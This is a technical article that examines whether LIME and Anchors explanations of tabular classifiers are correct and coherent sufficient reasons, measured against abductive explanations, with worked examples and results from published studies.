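# Do LIME, Anchors and abductive explanations agree with the classifier they explain?

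## What it means for an explanation to agree with the classifier

LIME and Anchors explain single decisions of a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into accepted and refused. Both treat the classifier as a black box. They run it on altered copies of the input, record the class each copy gets, and build an explanation from the results. LIME gives each feature of the input a weight, and Anchors produces an if-then rule. An abductive explanation, an idea from mathematical logic, is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the class, with no unnecessary facts. Researchers usually compute it from the classifier's internals.

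An applicant who is denied a loan may want to know why, and may even have a legal right to know, as Cooper and Amgoud note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024). If the explanation is false of the classifier, the applicant may fix the wrong thing. A set of explanations can also be inconsistent, meaning that no classifier could fit all of them even though each looks fine alone. Most of the evidence on how often these failures occur comes from tabular data (rows of named values, as in a bank's records) and from tree ensembles, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees.

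### Sufficient reasons

A classifier works on a finite list of features, each with a finite set of possible values. Features such as age and salary have too many values to be practical, so researchers first divide them into ranges. An *instance* is a combination of values, one for each feature, and the *feature space* $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all such combinations. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ that assigns a class $\kappa(x)$ to every instance $x$ in $\mathbb{F}$. These definitions are the same whether a neural network or a single decision tree computes $\kappa$.

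A *literal* is one feature with one value, such as "employed = no". An instance with ten features is a set of ten literals. A *sufficient reason* for the class of $x$ is a set $E$ of literals from $x$ that purportedly guarantees the class, whatever values the other features have. On this reading, "refused because unemployed" means that the classifier refuses every unemployed applicant, rich or poor, old or young. In symbols, $E \subseteq x$ and

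$$\forall y \in \mathbb{F}:\quad E \subseteq y \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(y) = \kappa(x).$$

A *counterexample* is an instance that contains all the literals of $E$ but gets a different class. An explanation is *correct* if it has no counterexample anywhere in the feature space, as the formula requires.

The complete instance is always a correct sufficient reason for its own class, because no other instance contains all its literals, but it is useless as an explanation. An *abductive explanation* must therefore also be minimal, meaning that $E$ satisfies the condition above and no proper subset of $E$ does. A correct sufficient reason that would stay correct without one of its literals is a *weak* explanation.

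Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a classifier that assigns class 1 when at least one of them equals 1. The instance 11 has three correct sufficient reasons: $f_1 = 1$ alone, $f_2 = 1$ alone, and the two together. The single literals are abductive explanations, and the pair is a weak abductive explanation. For the instance 00, only the pair $f_1 = 0, f_2 = 0$ is sufficient, because either literal alone also holds for an instance of class 1. One decision can therefore have several correct abductive explanations, so two explanations of the same decision can differ without disagreeing.

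Abductive reasoning works from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied it to machine-learning models in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. The class is the observation, the literals are the hypotheses, and the model supplies the background theory. They also linked the resulting explanation to the prime implicant from logic, a minimal set of literals that makes a formula true, which is why some papers call it a "PI-explanation". Others, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) records, call it a sufficient reason, and so reserve that term for minimal sets. The looser sense is more useful for judging LIME and Anchors because it also covers candidates that turn out to be false.

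Neither LIME nor Anchors offers quite this guarantee. LIME reports the weights of a linear model fitted around one input, and Anchors gives a rule with an estimate of how often the class stays the same when other features change. The strict condition is still a useful standard, because a person who reads "refused because unemployed" will probably assume it applies to the next unemployed applicant too.

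### Why explainers work from a sample

Checking the condition directly means looking at every instance that contains the explanation's literals. With $n$ binary features there are $2^n$ possible instances, and an explanation with $k$ literals covers $2^{n-k}$ of them, so a shorter explanation has to hold for more instances.

Checking an explanation against every possible instance quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets that illustrate this. One describes cars by six features, and its 1,728 rows are the entire feature space, so anyone can check an explanation against every row. The other describes chess positions by 36 binary features. Its feature space has about 69 billion instances, of which the dataset contains 3,196, and an explanation with three literals would cover about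 8.6 billion. Access to the model's internals helps, but not always enough. Even with that access, testing whether a set of literals is a correct sufficient reason is co-NP-complete in general. A counterexample is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, but no known method always rules one out quickly.

So explainers instead use a *sample*, a finite set $S$ of instances for which the classifier's predictions are known. An explanation is *valid on the sample* if it has no counterexample in $S$. This is the earlier formula with $S$ in place of $\mathbb{F}$, and checking it takes one pass through the sample. A *sample-based abductive explanation* is an explanation that is valid on the sample but would not be if any literal were removed. If $S = \mathbb{F}$, it is an ordinary abductive explanation.

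One counterexample in a sample refutes an explanation, because that instance also belongs to the feature space. Mencía and colleagues prove that a sample without counterexamples guarantees an explanation is correct only if the sample contains every instance that fits the explanation. If one fitting instance lies outside the sample, another possible classifier agrees with the actual one on the whole sample but gives that instance a different class. Nobody can tell from the sample which of the two classifiers is the real one.

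### Coherence

Correctness concerns one explanation at a time, whereas the other test compares explanations with each other. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) motivates this test with a loan example. A classifier accepts one applicant, with the explanation "age at most 45", and refuses another, with the explanation "salary at most 50K". (Each range counts as one value of its feature, so each explanation is a single literal.) Both explanations sound reasonable, but a customer aged 30 who earns 40K fits both, and so should get the loan according to the first and be refused it according to the second.

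Two explanations $E$ and $E'$ of instances with different classes conflict in this way whenever their union is consistent, meaning that it does not give one feature two different values. Some instance then contains both. A set of explanations has *coherence* if it contains no such pair. Two explanations avoid conflict only if they give different values to a feature they share. "Age at most 45" and "salary at most 50K" have no feature in common, so they conflict. The definition also covers cases where the same set of literals explains two different classes, or where one explanation contains the other.

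If two explanations are incoherent, at least one of them is incorrect. Incoherent explanations $E$ and $E'$ are given for applicants with different classes, yet some instance $u$ fits both. If both explanations were correct, $\kappa(u)$ would have to equal both classes, but the classifier assigns $u$ only one. Correct explanations are therefore always coherent.

Testing coherence therefore doesn't require access to the classifier. Anyone who has the two loan explanations can see that at least one is false. Finding out which requires a single query, on the 30-year-old who earns 40K. If there are only two classes, the answer refutes exactly one explanation, though the other may still have counterexamples elsewhere. If there are three or more, the classifier may assign this applicant a class that neither explanation predicts, which would refute both.

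Such conflicts can arise even when nobody has been careless. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (Amgoud, 2021) gives a sample of seven instances, each stating whether a person has a vacation, a concert, a meeting and an exhibition, and whether the classifier predicts that the person will go hiking. In this sample, everybody on vacation has no meeting and goes hiking, and everybody else has a meeting and does not go hiking. "No vacation" is therefore valid on the sample as a reason for not hiking, and "no meeting" is equally valid as a reason for hiking. Both reasons apply to somebody with neither a vacation nor a meeting, but the sample contains no such person, so it gives no basis for preferring either explanation.

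The feature space contains every combination of values, including impossible ones such as pregnant men, and it seems harsh to reject an explanation because of one of those. Cooper and Amgoud study a definition that counts only feasible instances, which can change whether an explanation is accepted. Their earlier classifier assigns class 1 when at least one feature is 1. If the instance 10 is impossible, $f_2 = 0$ alone suffices to explain the class of 00, because 10 was its only counterexample. Using this definition requires knowing the constraints, and Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier remark that this is usually hard in practice. The definition also makes no difference to the loan example, because many 30-year-olds earn 40K.

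### Coherent explanations can still be false

Explanations can be coherent and still contain an error, even though incoherence proves that there is one. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example. The classifier has two binary features and assigns class 1 exactly when they differ. The sample contains only 00 and 01. The explanation of 00 is "$f_2 = 0$", and the explanation of 01 is "$f_2 = 1$".

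| Instance | Actual class | In the sample? | Class according to the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | no | 1 |

Both explanations are valid on the sample, and they are coherent because no instance has $f_2$ equal to both 0 and 1. But both are false, since 10 is a counterexample to the first and 11 to the second. The only correct sufficient reason for the class of 00 is the whole instance, because changing either feature changes the class. This can't be seen from the sample, where $f_1$ never varies. If 10 were added, "$f_2 = 0$" would no longer be valid on the sample.

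The two explanations describe a possible classifier, one whose class is the value of $f_2$. It agrees with the actual classifier on the sample and disagrees with it everywhere else. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that if a coherent set of explanations is valid on the sample and explains every sampled instance, then some classifier agrees with the original on the sample and makes every explanation in the set correct. So coherence ensures that the explanations are true of some classifier, but not necessarily the one that made the decisions.

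Coherence does imply correctness if every instance in the whole feature space fits at least one explanation of its own class. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) show this in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* for explanations of classes rather than of single instances. Suppose that an explanation of class 0 had a counterexample $u$ of class 1. Then $u$ would also fit some explanation of class 1, and the two explanations would conflict at $u$. The four-point example has no such conflict because it includes no explanation of 10 or 11. Any explanation of 10 would conflict with "$f_2 = 0$", since both would fit 10. If the explanations cover only the instances in a sample, the same argument shows only that they are valid on that sample.

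Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use "correctness" as another name for coherence. Their central theorem is that no method that returns sample-based abductive explanations can guarantee both coherence and an explanation for every instance in the sample. In an experiment, they measure the proportion of "correct" explanations by counting those that conflict with no other explanation from the same sample. This count would include both false explanations of the four-point classifier. It can also leave out correct explanations. If the hiking classifier depends only on vacation, "no vacation" is correct, but the count would leave it out because it conflicts with the false "no meeting".

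## How LIME samples a neighbourhood and fits a linear model

Correctness and coherence do not apply directly to LIME's output because it is a list of weights. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method for text and images in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and their software package also has a version for tabular data. A classifier that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one instance. LIME therefore fits a linear model, called a *surrogate*, as a simpler stand-in for the classifier near that instance. It fits the surrogate on a sample of altered copies of the instance, called the *neighbourhood*, in which copies closer to the original count for more.

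### The algorithm

LIME chooses the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the original instance, $z$ is an altered one, and $f(z)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the class being explained. The surrogate $g$ takes as input $z'$, a simplified binary version of $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger when $z$ is closer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates.

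For tabular data, the documentation of the LIME package and a copy of its code, *lime tabular*, give these default steps:

1. LIME divides each numeric feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so each range holds about a quarter of the rows. A salary of 40K might become "salary between 35K and 50K".
2. It draws 5,000 instances. For each one it picks a range or value for every feature separately, as often as that range or value occurs in the training data. It then draws a specific number inside each chosen range.
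3. It runs the classifier on all of these and records the class probabilities. (The code stops with an error if the classifier returns only class labels.)
4. It rewrites each drawn instance as ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature that has the same range or value as in the original.
5. It gives an instance with $m$ of its $d$ features changed the weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where the kernel width $\nu$ is $0.75\sqrt{d}$.
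6. It fits a linear model to all the features, keeps the ten with the largest weights, refits the model on those and lists them. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them to the model one at a time instead.

LIME fits the linear model by ridge regression, which adds $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the weighted error. It uses scikit-learn's *Ridge* routine, where the default is $\alpha = 1$. With thousands of samples, a penalty that small has almost no effect.

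This neighbourhood is wide. LIME doesn't draw the new ranges close to the old ones, so only the weights make the sample local, and the default weights are fairly even. Because $\nu$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$, an instance with every feature changed has weight $\exp(-1/(2 \cdot 0.75^2)) \approx 0.41$ however many features there are, compared with 1 for an exact match. With ten numeric features, a drawn instance keeps each range with probability 1/4, so it changes seven or eight of them on average and keeps all ten about once in a million draws.

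### A worked example

The four-point classifier assigns class 1 exactly when its two binary features differ. To explain why 00 gets class 0, let the surrogate's target be 1 for instances in class 0 and 0 for instances in class 1. Suppose LIME draws all four instances equally often and applies no penalty. The table gives the surrogate's predictions when all instances have equal weight and when the weight halves with each feature that differs from 00.

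| Instance | Keeps $f_1 = 0$ | Keeps $f_2 = 0$ | Target | Prediction with equal weights | Weight by distance | Prediction with weights by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, both features get coefficient 0, even though both literals are necessary. Half of the instances that keep $f_1 = 0$ have the original class, and so do half of those that change it, so keeping it makes no difference on average.

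When instances are weighted by distance, 00 has weight 1 and 01 has weight 0.5. These are the two instances that keep $f_1 = 0$, and their targets are 1 and 0, so their weighted average target is 2/3. The same calculation for 10 and 11, which change $f_1$, gives 1/3. The coefficient of $f_1$ is the difference between these averages, 1/3, and by symmetry $f_2$ has the same coefficient. The intercept is 1/9, so the surrogate's value at 00 is $1/9 + 1/3 + 1/3 \approx 0.78$, while the true value is 1.

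So the kernel alone changes the explanation from "neither feature matters" to "both matter equally". LIME's default weights for two features are 1, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.41, which would give each feature a coefficient of about 0.22.

The kernel can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose only 40% of the training rows have $f_1 = 0$ and only 40% have $f_2 = 0$, so LIME draws zeros less often than ones. Equal weights now give each feature a coefficient of −0.2, as if $f_1 = 0$ were evidence against class 0, while halving the weight for each change gives about +0.14. At some weighting between these two, both coefficients are exactly 0. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove more generally that a coefficient can be zero at certain kernel widths. In their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they advise users not to read much into the size of the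 coefficients, because it also depends on the kernel width.

The LIME package also returns the surrogate's prediction at the original instance and its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the table's two fits $R^2$ is 0 and 0.2, so a user who checked it would know that the linear model fits badly.

### What the weights mean

The calculation with averages works for any number of features because LIME draws each feature independently and its kernel multiplies an instance's weight by the same factor for every changed feature. Apart from the effects of the penalty and sampling noise, each coefficient is the weighted average class probability among instances that keep the literal, minus the weighted average among those that change it. A coefficient of +0.3 for "employed = no" means that, over this neighbourhood, the probability of refusal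 is on average 0.3 higher for unemployed applicants than for the rest. The classifier can still accept many unemployed applicants.

Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the classifier's behaviour near the instance. In their example of a patient predicted to have flu, sneezing and headache contribute to the prediction and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it. They acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

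Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature the model never uses gets weight 0, up to sampling noise, and that for a linear model LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own coefficients. For models that divide the feature space into boxes, as decision trees do, they find artefacts that can mislead.

LIME can also credit a feature for its effect elsewhere in the input space. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 otherwise. They report that LIME has difficulty identifying the features that matter for a given instance of this model. This doesn't contradict the guarantee about unused features, because the model uses each of these features somewhere and LIME's neighbourhood extends across both regions.

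Garreau and von Luxburg also show that, because of the sampling, the weights depend only on the ranges into which the instance's feature values fall. If the classifier's cut-off for salary lies inside one of LIME's ranges, the classifier may accept one applicant and refuse another whose features all fall in the same ranges. Both applicants would get the same weights for the class "refused", and even the full list of ranges would not be a correct sufficient reason for either decision.

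### Reading the top features as a sufficient reason

To test whether a LIME explanation is correct, the tester must first convert it into a set of literals. The simplest way is to take the $k$ features with the largest weights, with their values from the original instance, and treat them as a sufficient reason. Published error rates for LIME rely on this kind of conversion. In the four-point example with points weighted by distance, $k = 1$ gives a single literal, which is not a sufficient reason, and $k = 2$ gives the whole instance, which is. The test result therefore depends on $k$, which the user chooses, and can also depend on whether the tester includes features with negative weights, such as the patient's lack of fatigue.

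A good objection to this test is that nobody claimed LIME would pass it. LIME's weights describe averages over a neighbourhood, and a counterexample doesn't show that any average is wrong.

Whatever LIME's weights mean technically, people may read the listed features as the reasons for the decision. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that users take an explanation to apply to exactly the instances that share the listed features. They did not test this on users, but it is plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves describe the highlighted symptoms as those that "led to the prediction". If users do read the list that way, LIME collects little evidence on whether the listed features guarantee the class. When an explanation lists five numeric features, a drawn instance shares all five ranges with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000, so only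 about five of the 5,000 samples provide such evidence. The surrogate's fit depends almost entirely on the other samples.

### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues propose linear explanations that perform better on this reading. They code a true literal as +1 and a false one as −1, and the two classes in the same way. An explanation is a list of weights $w$, at most $k$ of them non-zero, that satisfies the constraint

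$$w \cdot x = f(x).$$

This constraint requires the linear model to match the classifier's output exactly at the original instance. LIME does not impose it, so its linear model could give 0.78 instead of 1 in the four-point example.

They judge an explanation by its *relevance error*,

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \;\middle|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\right],$$

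where $D$ is the distribution from which they draw neighbours. For a classifier, this is the probability that a neighbour gets a different class from $x$, among the neighbours to which $w$ gives the same score as $x$. These include every instance that shares the listed features with $x$. Since $D$ gives every instance some chance of appearing, a relevance error of 0 implies that the listed literals are a correct sufficient reason. A small positive error means that they nearly are, or at least that counterexamples are rare under $D$.

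Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the *fidelity error*, which is the average squared difference between the linear model and the classifier over the whole neighbourhood, with the same factor of 1/4. The constraint connects the two errors because it makes the linear model predict $f(x)$ on every instance with the same score as $x$, so the model is wrong on those whose class differs. Instances with the same score as $x$ make up at least a fraction $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the neighbourhood, where $\sigma$ controls how tightly the neighbours cluster around $x$. The relevance error is therefore at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. For five features and $\sigma = 1$, where about a quarter of the features change in each neighbour, it is at most 4.79 times the fidelity error.

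They trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. They explained ten predictions from each network, giving every method the same 5,000 samples and a budget of five coefficients. LIME broke the constraint in all 160 cases. It often had a lower fidelity error than their exact method, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On Credit Approval, 4.3% of the matching neighbours got a different class under LIME's explanations, compared with 0.7% under the exact method's. On Nomao, the figures were 40.5% and 22.5%.

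More samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. They attribute this to the broken constraint, but I don't think that can fully explain the difference.

Adding the missing amount to LIME's intercept would satisfy the constraint without changing the relevance error, because the intercept adds the same amount to $w \cdot z$ and $w \cdot x$. The improvement must therefore come from the features and weights the optimiser chooses under the constraint. Even the improved explanations have many counterexamples, with an error of 22.5% on Nomao.

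### Instability and newer variants

LIME draws its sample at random, so two runs on the same instance can give different weights and even different top features. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists stability and fidelity among five recurring problems. An explanation is unstable if it changes a lot between runs or after a tiny change to the input, and it lacks fidelity if the surrogate doesn't capture what the classifier does.

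Larger samples reduce the variation between runs. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the sample grows. Those values can still be uninformative, as in the four-point example with equal weights, where the coefficients converge to 0.

Several variants change how LIME draws its sample. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling distribution, so it draws nearby instances more often instead of sampling widely and giving most instances little weight. DLIME removes the randomness by using clusters of real training rows. USLIME gives priority to instances for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, and CALIME generates instances that respect causal relations between features.

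Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, target the decision boundary, where the class changes. Their method starts from 150 points close to the instance. It pushes each point just far enough to change its class, then pushes the result back until the original class returns. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. On 18 neural networks for tabular data, the best variant had an average $R^2$ of 0.91, against 0.50 for LIME. After a small random change to the input, the overlap between the old and new top five features averaged 0.93 for the most stable variant and 0.88 for LIME.

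The gap in $R^2$ probably overstates the improvement, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own kind of neighbourhood. A linear model is easier to fit in ABLE's small neighbourhood than in LIME's, which covers the whole feature space. The variants with the best scores also need the network's gradients, so they don't treat it as a black box. The variant that uses only queries had an average $R^2$ of 0.83.

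Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, keep LIME's sampling but replace the linear model with a decision tree, which they convert into a small neural network and train further on the neighbourhood. They report consistently higher fidelity than with the usual surrogates. The four-point classifier shows why a tree can help. No linear model fits all four points, but a tree that splits on both features does, and its path for 00 contains both necessary literals.

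An explanation can score perfectly on stability and fidelity and still be wrong, because both are measured on sampled instances. On the earlier sample of just 00 and 01, a tree with a single split on $f_2$ would have an $R^2$ of 1 and return the false explanation "$f_2 = 0$" on every run.

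## How Anchors searches for a rule and estimates its precision

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to, so people may rely on it for inputs where it is wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, designed *Anchors* (2018) to fix this. It replaces LIME's weights with an if-then rule, which applies to exactly those inputs that meet its conditions. One rule, for a model that predicts bad loans, is "if the borrower's FICO credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan". A borrower with a score of 700 can see that this rule doesn't apply to them.

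### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a set $A$ of literals from the instance $x$. It resembles a sufficient reason, but it comes with a probability instead of a guarantee. That probability depends on a *perturbation distribution* $D$, which determines how often the sampler produces each instance. The *precision* of a rule is the share of perturbed instances matching the rule that keep the original class:

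$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[\kappa(z) = \kappa(x)\bigr].$$

Here $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is the distribution of perturbed instances when the literals in $A$ stay fixed. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95.

Computing this precision exactly is intractable for most black boxes, so Anchors estimates it from samples and requires

$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

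A rule's true precision is fixed, so the outer probability is over the random samples used to estimate it. Ribeiro and colleagues set the confidence parameter $\delta$ to 0.05, so a rule below the threshold should pass the test at most 5% of the time. This 5% is separate from the 5% of exceptions that a precision threshold of 0.95 allows.

*Coverage* is the probability that an instance drawn from $D$, with nothing held fixed, fits the rule. If several rules pass the test, Anchors chooses the one with the highest coverage, because that rule describes more of the classifier's behaviour.

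Making clear which instances an explanation covers seems to help people, though not always. In one study, 26 current or former machine-learning students predicted a classifier's answers on new instances and could decline if unsure. On income data, after one explanation, the anchor group got 100% of their predictions right, against 68% for the LIME group, but they answered only 43% of the questions, against 89%. After two explanations, the anchor group got 87% right and the LIME group 90%.

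### The search

An instance with $n$ features has $2^n$ sets of literals, too many to test one by one. Anchors therefore builds rules up gradually, using a method called beam search:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which fits every instance.
2. It makes new candidates by adding one literal from $x$ to each rule it has kept.
3. It estimates the candidates' precision by running the classifier on perturbed instances that fit them, and keeps the ten that look most precise.
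4. It draws more samples for any kept rule that might be an anchor, until a confidence interval for the rule's precision lies entirely above or below the threshold.
5. It records the passing rule with the most coverage. It then returns to step 2, ignoring candidates that cover no more than this rule, and stops when none are left.

Step 3 could waste many queries on poor candidates. To avoid this, Anchors treats the comparison as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one query, which counts as a win if the perturbed instance keeps the original class.

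The simplest version of Anchors keeps only one rule. In each round, it samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper confidence bound. It stops sampling when the second rule's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. With high probability, the chosen rule's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's. This tolerance affects which rules Anchors keeps for the next round, but step 4 still tests them against the full threshold.

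*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a small classifier that helps illustrate the search. The classifier decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade point average (GPA). It admits applicants who have work experience and a good GPA. It also admits first-time applicants who passed the exam and have either work experience or a good GPA.

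In this example, the applicant has all four advantages and the sampler draws each feature independently. The table compares a population in which half of the applicants have a good GPA with one in which 95% do. The other three features are evenly split in both.

| Rule | Precision, 50% with good GPA | Coverage | Precision, 95% with good GPA | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
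| Good GPA | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| First application | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Passed exam | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Work experience and good GPA | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

In the first population, no single literal reaches a precision of 0.95. The only pair that does is "work experience and good GPA", so Anchors returns that rule, which is a sufficient reason. In the second population, "work experience" reaches 0.95 on its own, and Anchors returns it because it covers slightly more applicants than the pair. But this rule is not a sufficient reason, since the classifier rejects an applicant with work experience, a poor GPA and a failed exam. The classifier is the same in both populations, so the rules differ only because the sampled applicants do.

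Some decisions need much longer rules. Ribeiro and colleagues show an example from the income data where the model gives the predicted class a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to the instance changes the prediction, and the anchor lists nine of the twelve features.

### Anchors and abductive explanations

Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a "probabilistic extension" of an abductive explanation. An abductive explanation always has a precision of 1. A rule with a true precision of 1 is guaranteed to be correct only if the sampler can generate every completion of the rule, meaning every combination of values for the other features. A correct rule is an abductive explanation if it is also minimal.

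Anchors does not check that a rule is minimal, although it prefers rules with high coverage, which tend to be short. For example, suppose the earlier classifier, which assigns class 1 exactly when two features differ, also receives 30 features that it ignores. If the sampler draws all values equally often, each of the two important literals alone has a precision of 0.5, the same as an irrelevant literal. The search can therefore discard both in the first round and end up with a rule that contains unnecessary literals.

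Removing literals one at a time afterwards is harder than for abductive explanations because adding a literal can lower a rule's precision. A correct rule stays correct when it gains a literal, but in the second admissions population, adding "failed the exam" to "work experience" lowers the precision from 0.96 to 0.95.

Published descriptions of anchors are not always this careful. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which presents an early version of the method, defines an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the rest of the instance irrelevant "with high probability". The 2018 paper omits this qualification and says that such changes "do not matter", though its next sentence adds that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". The guide to the version of Anchors in Alibi, a software library from the company Seldon, describes a review as negative whenever "not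 good" is present, regardless of the other words.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, takes "do not matter" literally and tests whether anchors are correct sufficient reasons. Most anchors failed on four of the five datasets. This is a fair test of the informal wording, but it is stricter than the formal definition.

Tolerating exceptions is useful because explanations that allow none can be long. Shih and colleagues explain why a classifier, based on 16 votes, identified one member of Congress as a Republican. The shortest abductive explanations contain nine of those votes.

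### Where the perturbed values come from

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and take all the other values together from a randomly chosen row of a dataset. Seldon's *anchor_tabular* source code does this by drawing random training rows and overwriting the features that the rule mentions. If the rule contains a range, such as "age between 35 and 45", the new ages come from training rows in that range.

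LIME draws every feature separately, so it can combine a retired person's income with a student's age. Anchors keeps the relationships among the features outside the rule, but can still break their relationship with the features the rule fixes. For example, if a rule fixes "age under 18", the remaining values may come from a married person with 30 years of work experience.

These artificial combinations can reveal counterexamples that the original rows cannot. In the hiking example, everyone in the sample was either on vacation with no meeting or not on vacation with a meeting. Anchors would test the rule "no meeting" by setting that value in rows of people who are not on vacation. If the classifier depends only on vacation, these altered rows would be counterexamples to the rule.

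But these artificial samples can also make a rule's precision differ from how often the rule holds for real people. Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants are unemployed and 5% have a guarantor, all of whom are unemployed. The bank's classifier accepts everybody with a guarantor and refuses every other unemployed applicant. To test the rule "refused because unemployed", the sampler marks random applicants as unemployed. Only 5% of them have a guarantor, so the rule's precision is 0.95. Among applicants who really are unemployed, a quarter have a guarantor, so the classifier refuses only 75%.

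### How much conflict the threshold allows

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors for different classes may fit the same instance. They consider this unlikely because anchors have high precision and because their procedure for choosing which anchors to show a user favours rules with little overlap. If it happened, they would want to alert the user and might suggest a higher precision threshold. The selection procedure doesn't help if every applicant gets an anchor for their own decision. High precision does limit the overlap, and a bound follows from their definition, though they don't calculate it.

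Suppose that rules $A$ and $B$ predict different classes, and that each has a true precision of at least 0.95 under one shared distribution. Let $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ be their coverages. An instance that fits both rules has only one class, so it is an exception to at least one of them. The exceptions to $A$ have a total probability of at most $0.05\,P(A)$, and similarly for $B$. Therefore

$$P(A \wedge B) \le 0.05\,P(A) + 0.05\,P(B).$$

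If $A$ covers 20% of instances and $B$ covers 10%, at most 1.5% of all instances fit both, which is up to 15% of the instances that $B$ covers. If $A$ covers at least 19 times as much as $B$, the bound allows $B$ to lie entirely inside $A$. One anchor could then predict refusal for all unemployed applicants while another predicts acceptance for a small group of them.

In the most extreme case, the larger rule is empty. According to Alibi's guide, this may happen if nearly all perturbed instances get the same class, as they can with very imbalanced data. If a bank refuses 96% of applicants, the empty rule has a precision of 0.96 for every refusal, and it conflicts with every anchor for an accepted applicant.

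The bound does exclude some conflicts between broad rules. If two rules have no features in common and all features are independent, the probability that an instance fits both is $P(A)P(B)$. For coverages of 20% and 10% this is 2%, which exceeds the limit of 1.5%, so the two rules can't both have a precision of 0.95. But two rules that cover 10% each would overlap on 1% of instances, exactly their limit, and narrower rules would overlap on less than theirs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three tabular datasets, and in five of the nine combinations the average anchor covered less than 10% of the test rows.

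The bound can fail if the precision estimates are wrong. If both rules in the 20% and 10% example have a true precision of 0.90, the limit doubles to 3%. The bound can also fail because the sampler tests each rule on a different distribution. In the guarantor example, "accepted because of a guarantor" has a precision of 1 and "refused because unemployed" has a precision of 0.95, each measured on its own perturbed samples. The bound would limit the overlap to 1.25% of actual applicants, but 5% of them fit both rules.

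### Three sources of counterexamples

With a threshold of 0.95, up to one in 20 of the perturbed instances that fit a rule can get a different class, even if the precision estimate is perfect. Raising the threshold reduces this share but usually makes rules longer and lowers their coverage.

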